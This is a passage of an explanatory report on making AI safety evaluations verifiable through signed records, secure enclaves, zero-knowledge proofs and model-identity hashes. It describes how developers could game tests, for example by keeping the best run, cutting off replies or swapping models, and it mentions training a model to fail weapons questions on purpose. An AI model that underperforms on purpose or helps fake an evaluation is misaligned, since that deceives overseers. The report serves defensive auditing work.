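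The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record. A hash check won't expose a record that the developer invented before the commitment, because its hash will match.

Records that the developer left out before committing are a bigger problem. The developer could run the whole test five times, commit to the logs of the best run and delete the rest. An auditor who checked all 2,400 records would find nothing wrong. If the evaluator committed to the list of questions in advance, the auditor could at least notice a missing question by counting. But somebody other than the developer has to control or record what the model does to detect extra runs.

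*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same idea inside the model. The developer commits to the intermediate values behind an answer, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B. However, the auditor sees only part of the computation, and the developer has to reveal the weights along the path.

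### Runs that an organisation certifies

A signed record of the run can show where the logs came from. Human certifiers already rerun economists' code and issue certificates. But Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, points out that readers often can't tell whether the authors helped, whether the computer had internet access or whether the certifier changed the code. TRACE (Transparency Certified) is a project to record these details in a standard form that people and programs can read.

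A TRACE-compliant system lists every file and its hash before the run. It runs the code and lists the files again, recording the software, the time and how far it isolated the machine. The organisation operating the system then signs the whole record. If the results file appears only in the second list, readers can tell that the run created it, even if the organisation removes the confidential data before publication.

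The record could help where nobody can rerun the work. Of the 384 papers that the American Economic Association's team assessed in 2025, 62 per cent used restricted data. The team got private access in only 45 per cent of those cases, which left it without such access for about a third of all the papers. A data centre could sign a record when the researchers first ran their analysis, so nobody would have to repeat it.

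The organisation vouches only for its process, not for the completeness of the package or the correctness of the analysis. Vilhuber wants organisations rather than individuals to sign, and notes that a data centre has no stake in any particular paper. An AI company does have a stake in the result of its own safety test.

An outside evaluator could run its test through a TRACE system and get a signed record of the questions, the grading code and the answers. But if the code sent the questions to the company's server, the record wouldn't show which model answered them. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes a way for a processor, rather than an organisation, to provide the signature. If the model also runs on that processor, the signature can cover the model too.

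### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a new key to encrypt the memory and destroys it when the enclave stops.
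2. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. It derives the signing key from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed report is the attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. Each also sends a random number that the attestation must include, which rules out an old report.
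4. The developer sends the model and the code that runs it through an encrypted connection. The evaluator sends the questions and the grading code.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code, and only then does the enclave run the test.
6. The enclave releases the result to whoever the parties have chosen, and they shut it down.

The hash in step 3 shows the parties what the software does only if somebody can build the same software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, it shows only that the software hasn't changed.

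Step 5 is awkward because both parties may have code they want to hide. Trask and colleagues let them redact it, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations such as addition and excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the developer's code without reading all of it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype built on Amazon's enclaves. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

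These enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. They produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an ordinary GPU produced 202. Schnabl and colleagues report prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an unprotected processor.

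They also had to compress the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though the set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process. An attested score for a compressed model therefore only roughly indicates how the full model would score.

### The pilots by OpenMined and its partners

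OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the software worked, but the model and dataset were both already public, so neither side had secrets to protect.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced the first double-blind test of a secret commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore.

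Both tests used PySyft on Google's cloud, and the paper describes AVERI's in detail. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. If that figure holds for this test, the overhead problem of the Amazon prototype has largely gone. The paper shows that the method worked, but it reports neither the model's score nor the number of prompts.

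They are frank about the gaps in the set-up:

- Google's software for running the model contains proprietary functions, so the partners could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

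An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the owner of the computer colludes with the chip maker. In this pilot, Google owned the model, the computer and the service that checked the attestation. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on sending prompts to an ordinary server, because the prompts are much less likely to end up in training data by accident. It gives weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. A different host would give the evaluators more independence, but Google would have to put its weights in another company's data centre.

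Larger models need many chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between GPUs, and Trask and colleagues plan to use clusters of this hardware next. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. Current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the attacker can work out secrets from the encrypted traffic. To fix this, manufacturers would have to change the processor's encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for that unrealistic.

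*πCreds* (2026) notes that an attacker who extracts the signing key can forge attestations. Such an attacker could sign a report of a test that never took place. Chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. A customer who rents a machine over the internet can't insert a device into it, but the owner of the data centre can. An AI company that hosts the enclave in its own building has this physical access, and it also has the strongest motive to cheat.

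Ordinary software mistakes can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, in an enclave system that Meta built to process WhatsApp users' messages with AI. One problem was that the system loaded some settings after the processor had taken its hashes. A malicious employee could have used those settings to start harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked normal. A one-off evaluation may not get the expert review that Meta's system had.

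Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Readers could then believe the score if they trusted any one of the manufacturers. But each enclave would hold a copy of the model and the questions, so a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify a statement without seeing the secret information behind it. For a test score, the statement is that a model with a certain hash gave these answers to these questions. Anyone can check the proof later without having to trust a chip maker.

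Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer commits to the weights and to the intermediate values of the computation, and expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the developer prove such a sum without the reader adding it up. In each round the reader sends a random number, the developer replies with a short formula, and the number of terms left to check halves, so a sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds. A developer who started with a false total would be extremely unlikely to receive random numbers that let the replies stay consistent. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in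 a table fixed in advance.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer makes a proof for each answer, and every proof includes the same hash of the weights. The developer can publish the proofs with the answers, so that readers can calculate the score. To hide the answers, it can make a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the accuracy follows from them. This is practical for multiple-choice questions but much harder if grading means running a program that the model wrote, because the proof then has to cover that program too.

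In 2024, generating these proofs was too slow for any serious use. Proving a single token from a language model with only 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes. At that rate, proving 2,400 one-token answers would have taken one machine 77 days.

Proofs have since come to require far less computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of the fastest current systems and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

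| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

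The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. But if each of the 2,400 questions was 1,024 tokens long and needed a one-token answer, FlashProve could prove the whole test on one H100 chip in about six hours, which a developer could afford for an important result.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. A company testing a secret model on 2,400 questions would use about an eighth of that number, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

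FlashProve hides the weights but, according to Solberg, proves less about the reply. By default, a proof covers only the most probable next token. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply against a looser standard, but a truncated reply still passes as complete. A company could exploit this in a safety test by cutting off a reply before its harmful part. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

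Both systems apply their proofs to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds in ways that vary between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most probable token as the standard version at 86.3 per cent of positions. But on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the standard ones. A company would still have to sell the whole-number version, or show separately that the difference between the versions doesn't matter.

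Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of the mutual privacy problem, because the developer still sees the test: it needs the questions to compute the answers and the proof. Bucknall and colleagues criticized South and colleagues' method for this, and faster proofs don't fix it. The evaluator can prevent the developer from tuning the model to the questions by choosing them after the developer has committed to a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this by having an auditor pick the inputs and the developer prove how well the committed model does on them. A proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The developer can still use the questions to train its next model.

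### A sound proof of a bad test

None of these methods shows that the test was any good. South and colleagues say their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". About a third of FrontierMath's hidden problems had fatal errors, and an enclave would still have certified the wrong scores. Such faults are harder to find if the enclave releases only a total. The evaluator should have the questions checked before the test and arrange to see the answers afterwards.

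Technical proofs of an evaluation also don't show that the model performed as well as it could. A developer could train a version to fail questions about biological weapons and load it into the enclave. The attestation would be genuine, but the low score would be weak evidence of what the model could do after retraining. An honest developer can also get a misleading result, for example by allowing too few tokens for each answer. Evaluators need other evidence to rule out these problems, such as tests in which they retrain the model or change its settings.

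### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A company may be tempted to submit a cautious model for the safety test and sell a more helpful one. To guard against this, it could publish an identity hash for each version, covering the weights, standing instructions, filters and settings. Readers could then check whether the tested version and the product have the same hash, without learning anything useful about the model itself. But a company could publish the tested version's hash while running a different model, so customers also need evidence that links the hash to the answers they receive.

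An enclave can provide this proof. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers also use the model inside an enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the public log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. Microsoft sells something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

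South and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which customers occasionally challenge the company to prove that a past reply came from the committed model. If the company used a different model for 5 per cent of its replies, 60 random challenges would reveal the substitution about 95 per cent of the time. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which replies customers will challenge.

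A hash changes completely if the company alters a single weight, so it can show that the model has been updated but not whether the update matters.

Many of these checks would be more precise if inference were repeatable, meaning that the same model, prompt and settings always gave exactly the same answer. Today's servers generally don't guarantee this, so an auditor who reruns one of the 300 sampled questions and gets different text can't tell whether the developer falsified the log or the server rounded a number differently. With repeatable inference, any difference would be evidence that the log, the model or the settings had changed.

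When a model picks its words partly at random, both runs also have to use the same seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The company shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try many and keep the one that gives the best answer. Sable derives the seed from a number the customer supplies.
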